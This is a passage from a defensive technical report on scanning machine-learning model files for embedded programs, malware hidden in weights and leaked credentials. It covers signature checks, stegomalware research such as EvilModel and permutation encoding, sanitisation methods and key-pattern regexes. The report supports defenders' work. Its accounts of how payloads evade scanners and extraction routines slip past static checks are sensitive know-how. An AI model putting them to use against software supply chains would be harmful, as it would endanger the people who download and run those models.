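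Universal Mach-O files need a different check because compiled Java classes also start with CA FE BA BE. The next four bytes of a universal file give the number of processor-specific versions it contains (Apple's header file, 2016), while in a Java class they hold two version numbers. FreeBSD's *cafebabe* (2024), a rule file for the `file` command, reads these bytes as one number and treats 1 to 19 as universal Mach-O and anything above 30 as Java. These ranges are far enough apart for now, because the rule file counts only 18 labelled Mach-O processor types and Java 1.2 classes already had version 46.

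*Fingerprinting .jnilib files*, a message on an OpenJDK mailing list, recommends a similar test and a more certain one, which follows the positions in the universal header and looks for a Mach-O signature at each. A scanner should do this anyway, since each version inside is a complete program that needs its own check. It should also report a match that turns out to be Java, because a Java class is compiled code and has no place in an array of weights.

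### Why real weights produce different numbers

Weights are not random bytes. Most are small numbers, often well below 1, and small numbers use only some of the possible byte values.

A 32-bit floating-point number has four bytes. In little-endian order, the last byte contains the sign and most of the exponent, which determines the number's magnitude. This report calls that byte the top byte. Large models also commonly use two 16-bit formats. Bfloat16 keeps only the last two bytes of a 32-bit number, and float16 divides its bits differently. In both, the second byte is the top byte.

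For any number between −2 and 2, the top byte in all three formats lies between 00 and 3F or between 80 and BF. The letters of the alphabet have values between 41 and 7A, and the first byte of the ELF signature is 7F, so none of these can be the top byte of an ordinary weight.

In bfloat16, every second byte is a top byte, so any two neighbouring bytes include one. Ordinary weights therefore can't produce "MZ" or the ELF signature. "MZ" would require a weight of at least 134 million, and the ELF signature would require a weight of 4,080 followed by one of 13,056. Float16 has a narrower range and gives less protection. A float16 weight of just over 20 can supply the M in "MZ", and two neighbouring weights of about 5.5 and 6.3 produce the whole ELF signature, though weights this large would still be unusual.

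In 32-bit weights, only every fourth byte is a top byte. "MZ" fits between top bytes at two of its four possible positions, so it appears about half as often as in random bytes. The ELF signature is four bytes long and always includes a top byte, so it can't appear. Ordinary 32-bit weights also can't produce the letters PE followed by two zero bytes, because one of the weights would have to be nonzero but smaller than 10^−38. So all 305,000 "MZ" matches fail the pointer check if their pointers lead to more weights.

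Quantised models store weights as small whole numbers to save space. In a typical 4-bit format, two weights share a byte, and most combinations occur often, so the bytes look nearly random. With 8 bits per weight, the values are mostly close to zero, so the weights that spell "MZ", 77 followed by 90, are both fairly rare.

| Contents of a 40 GB file | Expected "MZ" matches | Expected ELF matches |
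|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 610,000 | 9.3 |
| Bfloat16 or float16 weights | 0 | 0 |
| 32-bit weights | 305,000 | 0 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 6,600 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4-bit whole numbers | 700,000 | 5 |

The table's figures are calculated from assumptions about the weights. The floating-point rows assume little-endian weights between −2 and 2. The other two rows assume weights that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 32 steps for 8-bit numbers and 3.3 steps for 4-bit numbers. They also ignore the scale factors stored alongside the weights. Real files also contain text, and a tokenizer's vocabulary can easily include the letters MZ. A scanner therefore needs the structural checks on every file, even one where the table gives zero.

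The universal Mach-O signature differs because two of its bytes, BA and BE, can each be the top byte of a weight. CA FE BA BE read as a little-endian 32-bit weight is about −0.365, an ordinary value in some models. The same bytes can also straddle two weights, when a weight of about −0.00194 ends in CA FE BA and the next starts with BE.

The second case, straddling, matters more for large language models, whose weights are mostly much closer to zero than −0.365. A 40 GB file contains 10 billion 32-bit weights. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected number of chance matches for CA FE BA BE is about 23, all from straddling. Random bytes would give 9.3. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected number is about 190, nearly all from the single value −0.365. A scanner that reports this signature without further checks would therefore raise more false alarms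 on some real models than on random data.

Checking the count of processor versions, which follows CA FE BA BE, removes these matches. A count between 1 and 19 is stored as three zero bytes and one small byte. An ordinary weight can't produce those bytes because it would have to be nonzero and smaller than 10^−26. In a model where developers have removed unimportant weights, a weight of exactly zero can follow −0.365, but that gives a count of zero, and a universal file with no programs in it is meaningless.

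Safetensors and GGUF files record each tensor's number type, so a scanner can report it with a signature match to help a reviewer judge the match. An ELF signature in a 4-bit tensor may be an accident until the header checks pass. In a bfloat16 tensor, the same signature means the tensor contains values in the thousands, which need an explanation even before those checks. A reviewer can check for embedded machine code by reading the suspicious part of the tensor as numbers, because code usually decodes to a mixture of very large values, very small values and NaNs, unlike the weights around it.

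### Copying out the candidate

Once a candidate passes the checks, the scanner should save it as a separate file, a step analysts call carving. To do this, the scanner has to work out where the program ends. All positions in a program's headers are counted from the program's first byte, so the scanner adds the position of the match to each one.

In the invented Windows program, the PE signature starts at byte 232. The signature takes 4 bytes and the main header takes 20, so the optional header starts at byte 256. The optional header is 240 bytes long, so the section table starts at byte 496. Suppose the last section starts at byte 90,112 and is 4,096 bytes long. It then ends at 94,208, but the program may continue past that point, because many Windows programs have a digital signature in a certificate table, often after the last section. If the table starts at 94,208 and is 9,000 bytes long,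 the scanner should copy 103,208 bytes. A scanner that stopped at the last section would cut off the digital signature and change the checksum, and the copy would no longer match any record of the original program.

An ELF file ends where its header tables or the data they describe end, whichever is later. In an ordinary Mach-O file, the load commands give the position and size of each segment, and the scanner uses the end of whichever segment finishes last. A universal Mach-O file lists the position and size of every version inside it. Some programs have extra data after their official end, so it is sensible to keep a longer copy for the analyst as well as the exact one.

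If the program's calculated end lies beyond the end of the model file, the program is incomplete or the match is false. The scanner should report this rather than discard the candidate, because even an incomplete program among weights needs an explanation.

The team should store the copy of the embedded program in an isolated environment, without permission to execute. It can first compare the copy's checksum with those of known programs, which doesn't require uploading anything. It can then run an antivirus scan, because the copy is usually within size limits that the whole model exceeded. Finally, an analyst can examine the code or run it in a sandbox.

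The report should include the model file's checksum, the candidate's position and size, and the name of the tensor or archive entry that contains it. For example, in a safetensors file with an 80,000-byte header, a tensor that starts 500,000,000 bytes into the data is at position 500,080,008 in the file, counting the 8-byte length field. The reviewer can use the name to look for code that might extract the program.

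If somebody has put a working program into a tensor, the team needs to know why, even if antivirus software doesn't flag it. New malware may have no antivirus signature yet, and attackers can use legitimate administration tools.

### Files that contain programs by design

A llamafile combines a model and the program that runs it in one executable. Protect AI's *Balancing Velocity and Vulnerability with llamafile* (2025) describes its three layers: a shell script that detects the operating system, executable sections for Windows, Linux, macOS and BSD, and a ZIP archive with GGUF weights. The file starts with a wrapper that includes Windows, ELF and Mach-O headers. A search for executables should therefore find several matches in every llamafile, and those matches do not show whether somebody has tampered with it.

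It is useful to check whether the program part of a llamafile is the official one. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, notes that parts of the executable are identical in different llamafiles, whatever model they contain. It recommends checking those parts with checksums or digital signatures and refusing to run a file if they have changed. Checksums differ between versions of the llamafile software, so the comparison has to use the file's stated version. The company's scanner raises an issue when it finds a non-standard block of code that would run when somebody uses the model, rather than flagging every llamafile.

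A check of a llamafile has to cover its shell script as well as its executable sections. Protect AI reports that its bug bounty program found a way to alter the script while still passing a check on the ELF part and leaving the model working normally. Llamafiles restrict their own access to the system on some computers, but this is weak protection against a malicious llamafile because whoever modifies the program can remove the restriction.

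Protect AI suggests using an official llamafile from Mozilla, where the project started, and keeping the weights in a separate file. This is the best option for most teams because they can verify one small program once and use it with many models. The weights are then in an ordinary GGUF file, which should not contain an executable.

File names don't reliably show whether an executable contains a model. According to ModelAudit's package page, its llamafile scanner accepts files ending in .llamafile or .exe and files with no extension. An ordinary Windows program called model.exe would also match, so a reviewer should confirm that the file contains a model.

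Compiled models can also legitimately contain executables. Some compilers turn a model into machine code, and the package may include a shared library, which is an ELF file on Linux. ExecuTorch, PyTorch's format for phones and other small devices, can use an archive, and Promptfoo says ModelAudit checks that archive for executables. Compiled code for NVIDIA's graphics processors also uses the ELF format, with processor number 190. Linux can't directly start a file with that number in its ELF header, but the file still contains code.

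A search for executable signatures can miss plugins for inference engines, the programs that run trained models, because the model file may contain only the name of the plugin's library. For example, NVIDIA's TensorRT stores optimised models in .engine or .plan files, which can refer to plugins that add operations. ModelAudit checks these files for names of Linux shared libraries (.so files), suspicious paths such as /tmp/, and unauthorised plugins. Finding a library's name doesn't mean the scanner has examined the library, so the team has to locate it on the production machine, or wherever the installation gets it from, and check it separately.

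To judge a program in a model, a reviewer can compare the file's declared format with the program's location, then look for a trusted checksum or signature:

| Finding | Possible legitimate reason | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A program inside a safetensors, GGUF or NumPy tensor | None in normal use | An explanation from the publisher, and a check for code that extracts it |
| Several executable headers in a llamafile | The format is an executable | A match with the official release, including the script |
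| A shared library in a compiled package | The compiler produced it | The publisher's checksum, or a fresh build from the original model |
| A library name in a TensorRT engine | The model uses a plugin | The library itself, from a trusted source |
| A Windows program next to PyTorch weights | A demonstration or installer | A reason to keep it, since the weights don't need it |

A checksum helps detect tampering only if it comes from a source that an attacker could not have changed along with the model. A checksum in the same repository mainly protects against damaged downloads. For a compiled package, rebuilding it and comparing the results gives stronger evidence, but different compiler versions can produce different bytes from the same model, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

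The location of a digital signature depends on the file format. A signed PE file has it in the certificate table, and a Mach-O file can have a load command that points to its code signature. The ELF header has no field for a signature, so Linux publishers often supply one in a separate file. The reviewer has to verify any signature with a suitable tool, because the presence of a certificate doesn't prove that the signature is valid. A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the signed content hasn't changed since it was signed, but it doesn't show why the program is inside a tensor.

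### What attackers have put in public models

None of the malicious models in Chhabria's article about ModelAudit contains a complete Windows, Linux or macOS program. Chhabria writes that JFrog found roughly 100 models on Hugging Face with payloads similar to his own example, a pickle that runs an operating-system command. His other examples are pickles that call functions or load custom classes, and the TFLite demonstration file with dangerous operations. The article is one company's selection, so it is weak evidence about how rare complete programs are in public model files.

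Attackers might not bother to embed a program in a model file, because a pickle that can run a command can also download a program from a server. The command takes less than a hundred bytes, and the attacker can replace the program later without changing the model. Embedding a program makes more sense when the target computer has no internet access, or when the attacker expects someone to monitor its connections. Teams that run models on isolated networks therefore have more reason than most to search the tensor data for executables.

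## Payloads spread across the weights

The search for executable signatures finds a program only if its bytes are next to each other in the file. An attacker can instead split the program into bits and spread them over millions of weights. Hiding data inside other data is called steganography, and researchers call malware hidden this way stegomalware.

A 32-bit weight has a sign, an exponent and 23 bits for its digits. The low-order bits, at the end of those 23, barely affect the value. Changing the last bit of a weight of 0.02 changes it by about two billionths. A model with a billion such weights could hold 125 MB of other data, one bit per weight, and still give practically the same answers.

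The ELF signature is 32 bits long. Spread over 32 weights, it takes up 128 bytes of the file, with 31 bits of ordinary weight between signature bits. A scanner that looks for 7F 45 4C 46 finds nothing, and it can't check the header because that is in pieces too. It could collect the last bit of every weight and search the result, which would catch the simplest arrangement. But the attacker chooses which weights and bits to use, and in what order, and can encrypt the program first, so the scanner would have to guess all of this.

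### From image models to language models

Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) gave an early demonstration in *EvilModel*. They hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB copy of AlexNet, an image-recognition model, and lowered its accuracy by about 1%. They had to retrain the rest of the model to keep the loss that small. Without retraining, they could hide at most 26.8 MB within the same limit. They filled the model with many copies of small malware samples, so 36.9 MB is the model's total capacity, not the size of one program.

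Large models tolerated the changes much better than small ones. A 12.8 MB sample left the accuracy of VGG19, a 548 MB model, unchanged at 74.2%. A 7.1 MB sample reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, a 14 MB model, from 71.9% to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues also uploaded some of the infected models to VirusTotal, where none of 58 antivirus engines flagged them. At least half of the engines had flagged each of the small samples when the researchers uploaded it on its own.

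In *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023), Agrawal, Jou and colleagues measured how many low-order bits of each weight they could overwrite in ten kinds of model before accuracy fell. In every case, they could overwrite more than half of the bits. The capacity ranged from 7.04 KB for a simple statistical classifier to 44.74 MB for the image model InceptionV3.

Data stored directly in low-order bits is fragile, because any further training changes those bits. MaleficNet, a method from 2022, spreads a weak signal over many weights and adds error-correcting codes, which makes the hidden data more likely to survive retraining or the removal of unimportant weights. Wood and Stringer, who describe MaleficNet this way in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026), have also published a method that doesn't change the value of any weight.

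### Data in the order of rows and columns

Each neuron in a layer has its own row of weights. Swapping two neurons and making the matching swap in the next layer doesn't change the function the network computes, so the order of the neurons can carry information. Three rows can be arranged in six orders, so their order can encode one of six messages. With n rows there are n! orders, which can encode about log₂(n!) bits.

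A single order of 4,096 items can hold 43,250 bits, or about 5.4 KB. Language models can hold much more because they have many layers, and the items in each could be reordered separately. Wood and Stringer calculate 714 KB for Mistral 7B, 3.8 MB for Llama 3.3 70B and 16.7 MB for GPT-OSS 120B. The malware samples in the MaleficNet experiments ranged from a few kilobytes to megabytes, so the smaller ones would fit in any of these models.

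To test the method, the researchers filled Mistral 7B to capacity with an animated image and padding, saved the model as a safetensors file, and recovered the image intact. The altered model agreed with the original on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) 98.7% of the time. The differences come from rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. An ordinary 8-bit version of Mistral agreed with the original slightly less often, 98.4% of the time, so a team that tests only the model's performance is unlikely to notice the change.

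Current scanners can't read a payload encoded in the order of the weights because its bytes aren't in the file. A scanner would have to interpret the weights as tensors, work out the attacker's reference order, and decode the difference between the two orders into data. Wood and Stringer know of no general-purpose scanner that does this. Tests on the weights' values don't help either, since reordering leaves the set of values unchanged.

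In one theoretical case, a defender can prove that a model carries no message of this kind. Four rows, for example, have 24 possible orders. A four-bit message needs 16 of them and a five-bit message would need 32, so the encoder uses 16 and never produces the other eight. Wood and Stringer write that a defender who knows the reference order and finds the rows in one of those eight can certify the model as untampered with no chance of error.

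This certificate rules out only the paper's encoder, so the same model could still have data in its low-order bits. It also fails if the attacker derives the reference order from a secret key, because the defender then can't tell used orders from unused ones.

Even without a secret key, few honest models would qualify for a certificate by chance. The unused orders are always fewer than half of the possible ones, and Mistral 7B has 33 orders that must all pass, since any one of them could hold a small payload. If honest models have random orders, fewer than one in eight billion would pass on all 33. A publisher could deliberately rearrange a model to pass, but a user with the tools to do that can shuffle the model at random, which destroys the payload and makes a certificate unnecessary.

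### Statistical checks

If the last bits of an untouched model's weights behave like coin flips, about half of them are ones. Suppose an attacker has stored a 125 KB script in the last bits of a million weights, and 46% of the script's bits are ones. Those last bits then contain 460,000 ones. In an untouched block of the same size, they would contain about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so the count is 80 standard deviations too low.

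A scanner misses the same script if it counts over an entire model with 7 billion weights. The standard deviation of the count is then about 42,000, so a shortage of 40,000 ones is ordinary variation. The scanner therefore has to run this test on one block at a time.

Compressing or encrypting the payload defeats the test, because the hidden bits then look random too. Many programs look nearly random even without this step. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the randomness of two real malware samples on a scale from 0 to 1. A JavaScript file scored 0.603 and a compiled program scored 0.994.

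Models converted from bfloat16 to 32-bit floating point are easier to check. The conversion sets the last 16 bits of every weight to zero, so any nonzero bits there show that something changed the weights afterward. This could be a hidden payload or harmless further training in the 32-bit format.

Detectors built for smaller networks may not work on language models. *MEASER* (2025), a study of malware hidden in open language models, reports that an existing detector called X-LSB missed the study's payloads even at the hiding method's minimum setting, because the method spreads a weak signal over many of the larger weights. The researchers also found that calculating the detector's measurements for billions of weights would take too much computing power. They tested only one detector, against their own attack, so the result doesn't rule out a better one. They suggest that future detectors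 focus on the most significant weights. For now, a clean result from a statistical check is weak evidence that a language model contains no hidden data.

### Comparison with a trusted original

Hidden data is easy to detect if the publisher's original is available and the suspect file should be an exact copy. If the checksums differ, an analyst can compare the tensors to see how the files differ. Differences only in the low-order bits suggest that somebody has overwritten them, while the same numbers in a new order suggest a permutation.

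But a team that has the trusted original can deploy that instead, so comparing the two is mainly useful for investigating a copy that is already in production or that came from an unofficial mirror.

Comparison with a trusted copy is much less useful for modified models, which are common on Hugging Face. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a new purpose, can change almost every weight, so differences from the original don't prove tampering. Wood and Stringer expect attackers to exploit this by presenting a malicious model as a fine-tuned or quantised version of a trusted one. A team that wants a quantised model can avoid the problem by making its own from the trusted original. Somebody else's fine-tuned model usually has no trusted copy to compare it with.

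### Removing hidden data without finding it

A team can also sanitise a model by altering its weights just enough to destroy any hidden data, without needing to know whether there is any. GrayShield, for example, overwrites the last 19 of the 23 mantissa bits in each weight it treats. The new bits don't depend on the old ones, so an attacker who reads them learns nothing about the payload, however much error correction it included.

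Foundjem and colleagues tested GrayShield on two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, and two image models, ViT and Swin. The payloads were the 134 KB JavaScript file and the roughly 9 MB compiled program. Before treatment, they could recover effectively every hidden bit. Afterwards they got about half of the bits right, as guessing would. Accuracy, measured on 512 examples, changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points, which is less than the effect of one example and could easily be chance. The treatment took 54 milliseconds per model.

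They compared GrayShield with six other treatments. The averages below cover five ways of storing the payload, including repeated copies and error correction, across the four combinations of model and payload they completed for this comparison.

| Treatment | Hidden bits still correct | Size of accuracy change (percentage points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.0% | 0.10 | 54 ms |
| Overwriting with one fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.13 | 44 ms |
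| Rounding to 8 bits | 50.2% | 0.17 | 882 ms |
| Fine-tuning | 54.5% | 0.45 | 13.2 s |
| Adding random noise | 61.8% | 0.04 | 620 ms |
| Changing selected weights | 91.2% | 0.07 | 1.5 s |
| Flipping random bits | 98.3% | 0.02 | 2.6 s |

Overwriting every low-order bit with the same fixed pattern was as effective as GrayShield on average, and slightly faster. Foundjem and colleagues prefer GrayShield because its results varied less and it shifted the weights' distribution about 25 times less. Their proof covers both methods, so the choice between them matters much less than overwriting all of the low-order bits. Rounding the weights to 8 bits worked about as well, which suits teams that already quantise their models.

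These results apply to a narrow set of cases. The models had between 86 and 125 million 32-bit weights, while many large language models use 16-bit weights, which have far fewer digit bits that could hide a payload. By default, GrayShield also skips the embedding layers, which turn the input into numbers, and the final classification layer. A payload in those layers or in the higher bits would survive.

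Data that doesn't depend on particular bits is harder to erase. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, July 2026) reported that setting the last bit of every weight to zero erased data stored directly in those bits but left data spread across large groups of weights intact. The surviving data was 14 bits about the model's training settings, not a program. Zeroing one bit is much milder than overwriting 19, so the finding doesn't show that GrayShield would have failed.

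*MEASER* gives a stronger reason for caution, because replacing enough of the language models' low-order bits with random ones to remove the payload also sharply reduced the models' performance. GrayShield overwrites exactly the bits that held its test payloads, whereas *MEASER*'s payload was a signal spread across large weights.

Wood and Stringer instead propose shuffling the rows and columns at random in a way that leaves the model's function unchanged. This erases a message stored in the order itself and scrambles data in low-order bits, because an extraction program no longer finds the right weights in the right places. They tested it against MaleficNet and two older hiding methods on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, and could not recover the payload in any trial. Shuffling also removed the animated image from Mistral 7B, and the treated model's most likely next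 token still matched the original's 98.75% of the time.

An earlier shuffling method, NeuPerm, never removed payloads from TinyLlama's embeddings, because it doesn't reorder them. In the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, it removed between 77% and 98% of payloads. It missed the rest because a random shuffle can leave some items where they were. TinyLlama has four groups of attention weights, and 7 of the 24 possible shuffles leave at least two of them in place. Wood and Stringer use only shuffles that move every item.

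Shuffling seems the best of these treatments for language models, though the evidence for it comes from its developers. The tool depends on the model's architecture, so each new design needs more programming. It also has to load the weights without running any code that came with them. Like every form of sanitisation, shuffling changes the file's checksum, so the team should verify the publisher's checksum or signature first, then treat the model, test it again and record the new checksum.

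### The code that extracts the payload

Like a program stored in one piece, a payload spread across the weights needs other code to extract and start it. Wang and colleagues assume a receiver program is already running on the victim's computer. Wood and Stringer assume a small routine runs when the model loads, either from a pickle or from code packaged with the model. The routine consists mainly of ordinary tensor operations and contains none of the malware's bytes, so a signature scanner has little to match.

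The routine could arrive separately from the model, for example in a software package that the model needs. Attackers have delivered ordinary malware this way. Foundjem and colleagues note that in December 2022, the official Python package index distributed a malicious version of torchtriton, a component of PyTorch's test releases.

However the extraction routine arrives, it has to turn weights into raw bytes and then execute those bytes or save them as a program. Model code has little legitimate reason to do both, so reviewers should look for that combination in the required packages as well as in the code that ships with the model. Because the hidden program can't start without such a routine, searching for load-time code matters more here than any test on the weights. If a model consists only of safetensors files and is loaded by trusted software, a program hidden in it can't start unless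 an extraction routine is already on the computer, which would be a more urgent problem than the model.

Some extraction routines may still get past a static scan. *MEASER* therefore recommends monitoring the model while it loads and blocking suspicious requests to the operating system.

### Whether attackers use these methods

Attackers have hidden malware in images for years. *Stegomalware* (Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues, 2021) describes how LokiBot's operators hid malicious code in a PNG file to get it past email security tools. Hiding malware in model weights appears to be confined to research so far. According to Wood and Stringer, real attacks with compromised models typically keep the malicious code and data separate from the weights.

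Two cases from 2026 fit that description. In March, somebody uploaded a supposed Qwen2 language model to Hugging Face that had no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that users downloaded it 108 times in three days. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of an OpenAI release that had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. Its malicious code was in a Python file, loader.py, which downloaded and ran a program that steals information from Windows computers.

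The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried, because current scanners would not detect such a payload. But an attack would also need code to extract the payload, and analysts are more likely to find that code. Most teams should therefore check the code around a model first, and consider sanitising the weights when a model comes from an unknown publisher and will run on a sensitive system.

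## Finding passwords, keys and tokens

Passwords, keys and tokens are usually stored as text, so finding them is mostly a text search. This is difficult because model files contain thousands of harmless strings that look like credentials.

### How secrets get into model files

Secrets usually end up in a model folder because software saved more than the developer realised. For example, Hugging Face's training library writes its settings to training_args.bin, which many publishers upload along with the weights. The file is a pickle, and the settings can include the access token for uploading the finished model. Other pickles carry the same risk, because pickle normally saves all of an object's attributes. If a data-loading object stores a database password, saving the object also saves the password.

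Text files can leak secrets too. A configuration file may list a service's address next to an API key, the string that identifies a program to the service. A notebook saves code together with its output, so a key that a developer printed once stays in the file until somebody clears the output. Sample code in a model card may contain a real key if it was copied from a working script.

Some addresses contain credentials. In `postgresql://trainer:example-password@db.example.com/runs`, the text between the second colon and the @ sign is a password. Cloud storage services also issue signed links, which let anyone who has one open a file until the link expires. A configuration file that records where the training data came from can contain either, so a scanner should split each address into its parts and check them for credentials.

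Images can also contain credentials. *Hugging Face security analysis*, a newsletter summary by it4sec of somebody else's research, reports that the image tool ComfyUI could save its entire workflow, including API keys, in the metadata of the PNG files it produced. Although the report is secondhand, it is a good reason to scan the sample pictures that come with an image model.

Secrets spread further when the applications containing them are copied. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) found an access token for the official Hugging Face account of Replicate, a model-hosting company, in the container images of one of Replicate's applications and 76 others.

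Truffle Security's *TruffleHog Partners with Hugging Face to Scan for Secrets* explains that Git keeps old versions of models, datasets and hosted applications on Hugging Face. A scan of only the latest version misses a key that somebody deleted last month, although anyone can still download it. Truffle Security's secret scanner, TruffleHog, can search a repository's history.

The scanner should parse each file before searching it for text. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed API keys. Of the keys it found, 67% were in plain text, 18% were written as Unicode escape codes and 15% were in base64. The shares may differ for model files, but JSON allows the same escape codes. NumPy's text arrays use four bytes per character, so a key stored in one has three zero bytes after each character, and a plain byte search misses it.

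According to Promptfoo, ModelAudit looks for credentials such as cloud API keys, access tokens, private keys, database addresses with passwords, and Slack and Discord webhooks (addresses that let anyone who knows them post messages). Its stated credential checks don't cover safetensors or GGUF, and its documentation has no entry for notebooks. A team can fill these gaps by running a general secret scanner on notebooks and on text extracted from GGUF metadata and safetensors headers.

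### Secrets that a language model has memorised

Several studies cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) have shown that a language model can reproduce secrets from its training text. A byte search of the weights can't find a memorised key because training spreads the information over many weights instead of storing the key's characters. The key appears only when the model generates text, so looking for memorised secrets requires prompting the running model, which is outside the scope of a static scan. Even a long series of prompts can't prove that the model has memorised no secrets.

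*Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* reports that code models most easily memorise certain keys that look random character by character but much less random once the tokenizer splits them into fragments.

A scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, according to Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*. The scan doesn't show how many of these any model has memorised. A team that trains its own model can search the text for credentials before training, when ordinary pattern matching still works. After training, the reliable remedy is for the key's owner to revoke it, because a revoked key does no harm if the model repeats it.

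### Patterns for particular providers

The most precise way to find a stored secret is to search for a provider's own key format. An access key ID from Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, can consist of the letters AKIA followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A scanner can find these with a regular expression, a formula that describes a text pattern:

`AKIA[A-Z0-9]{16}`

A scanner can search for the fixed prefixes of known credentials, such as the `AKIA` in `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE`, a sample key from Amazon's documentation. Stripe's secret payment keys start with `sk_live`, Google's API keys usually start with `AIza`, and many private key files start with five hyphens and the word BEGIN. *How Bad Can It Git?*, a 2019 study of GitHub, searched for private key files and for keys in the distinctive formats of 11 platforms, and found leaked secrets in more than 100,000 repositories.

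An AWS key ID works only with a longer secret key, which has no fixed prefix. TruffleHog looks for both. A scanner that finds only the ID should still report it, because the secret key may be elsewhere in the folder.

Provider patterns miss any secret without a distinctive format. *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) gives the example of OpenCage, a mapping service whose keys are 30 random letters and digits. Passwords that people make up are even harder to detect because they can be almost any text.

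### General patterns and entropy

To find secrets without a known format, a scanner can look for any sufficiently long string of suitable characters and measure how random it is. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string made up by the i-th different character, and H is in bits per character. In `passpass`, half of the characters are s, a quarter are p and a quarter are a:

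H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5

In `k7Qz9mXb`, each of the eight characters is different and makes up one eighth of the string:

H = 8 × (1/8 × 3) = 3

A rule that flags strings above 2.5 bits would flag the second string and pass the first.

The threshold has to suit the length of the string, because a string of n characters can have an entropy of at most log₂ n bits per character. A 16-character string can't score above 4. A rule with a threshold of 4.5 can't flag any string shorter than 23 characters, however random it is.

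Entropy is also a poor measure of how easy a password is to guess. The string `password12345678` scores 3.875 out of 4 because s is the only character that repeats. It is a weak password, but a scanner should still report it if it works. The method is much better suited to long, machine-generated keys. Many scanners also look for a nearby word such as `secret` or `api_key`, which helps them find short passwords.

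*Secret Breach Prevention in Software Issue Reports* (2024) tested detection methods on 54,148 strings from GitHub issues, of which 5,881 were real secrets. Regular expressions and entropy checks flagged most of the real secrets (high recall) but also many harmless strings (poor precision).

### Checking whether a key works

A scanner can settle many doubtful cases by testing the credential with its provider. TruffleHog checks whether an AWS key is live by calling GetCallerIdentity, a function that changes nothing and, if the key works, returns the account it belongs to.

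Demir and colleagues used TruffleHog to check keys for 14 services. It found about 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 (0.09%) worked. The share depended heavily on the service:

| Service | Candidates | Working keys | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| AWS | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | Under 0.1% |
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | Under 0.1% |

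Nearly all the failures came from one GitHub pattern, which accepts any 40 hexadecimal characters and so also matches tracking codes and file fingerprints. The failed AWS and Stripe candidates, however, had the right format, and Demir and colleagues conclude that their owners had already revoked or replaced them. A failed check can therefore mean either that the string was never a key or that it was a working key until recently.

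A credential may also fail verification because the check didn't work. During follow-up checks, Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio seem to have blocked the researchers' IP address. A scanner should record these results as "unknown", not "invalid". Some secrets, such as a private key for a company's own server, have no provider that can verify them.

Testing whether a candidate string is a working credential requires a network connection, which the isolated environment for unpacking untrusted files shouldn't have. A team can run the test on a separate machine that receives only the candidate strings. Each request sends a string to an outside company, so a false match could disclose private text. A request may also set off an alarm, because some companies plant fake keys and watch for anyone who tries them.

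The legal problem is more serious when the key belongs to somebody else. A liveness check logs in with the key, and a publisher who leaks a key by accident hasn't given anyone permission to use it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the United States prohibits unauthorised access to computers, as does Britain's Computer Misuse Act in similar terms. Whether one harmless request breaks the law may depend on the country and the details, so a company should get legal advice before it turns on automatic checks for third-party models. The provider's terms may also forbid these checks.

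Researchers do run such checks, with precautions. Demir and colleagues first read the code for each check to make sure it was harmless, used only the status code of the reply, and didn't store the rest. They later listed the repositories that the 119 working GitHub tokens could open and found 9,720, of which 4,270 were private. A company vetting somebody else's model doesn't need to make such a list.

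The safest policy is to check the organisation's own secrets automatically and ask other owners about theirs. Zhou and colleagues scanned a company's code with its permission and asked the developers about 104 suspected secrets. The developers confirmed 38 as valid.

### Which rules work on tensor data

The chance-match formula for executable signatures also works for key patterns. If a rule accepts m different characters at some position, a random byte matches there with probability m/256. For the AWS pattern in 40 GB of random bytes, the expected number of matches is:

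40,000,000,000 × (1/256)⁴ × (36/256)¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000000000002

That is about one match in 5 trillion files. A rule that accepts any 16 base64 characters does much worse. Base64 uses 64 characters, so a random byte matches with probability 1/4:

40,000,000,000 × (1/4)¹⁶ ≈ 9.3

| Rule | Expected matches in 40 GB of random bytes | Use on tensor data? |
|---|---|---|
| AKIA and 16 capitals or digits | Practically 0 | Yes |
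| Five hyphens and the word BEGIN | Practically 0 | Yes |
| Any 40 hexadecimal characters | Practically 0 | Only as a sign of stray text |
| Any 16 base64 characters | 9.3 | No |
| Any 8 printable characters | 14 million | No |

An entropy filter doesn't remove the nine base64 matches, because they really are random and most would score close to the maximum.

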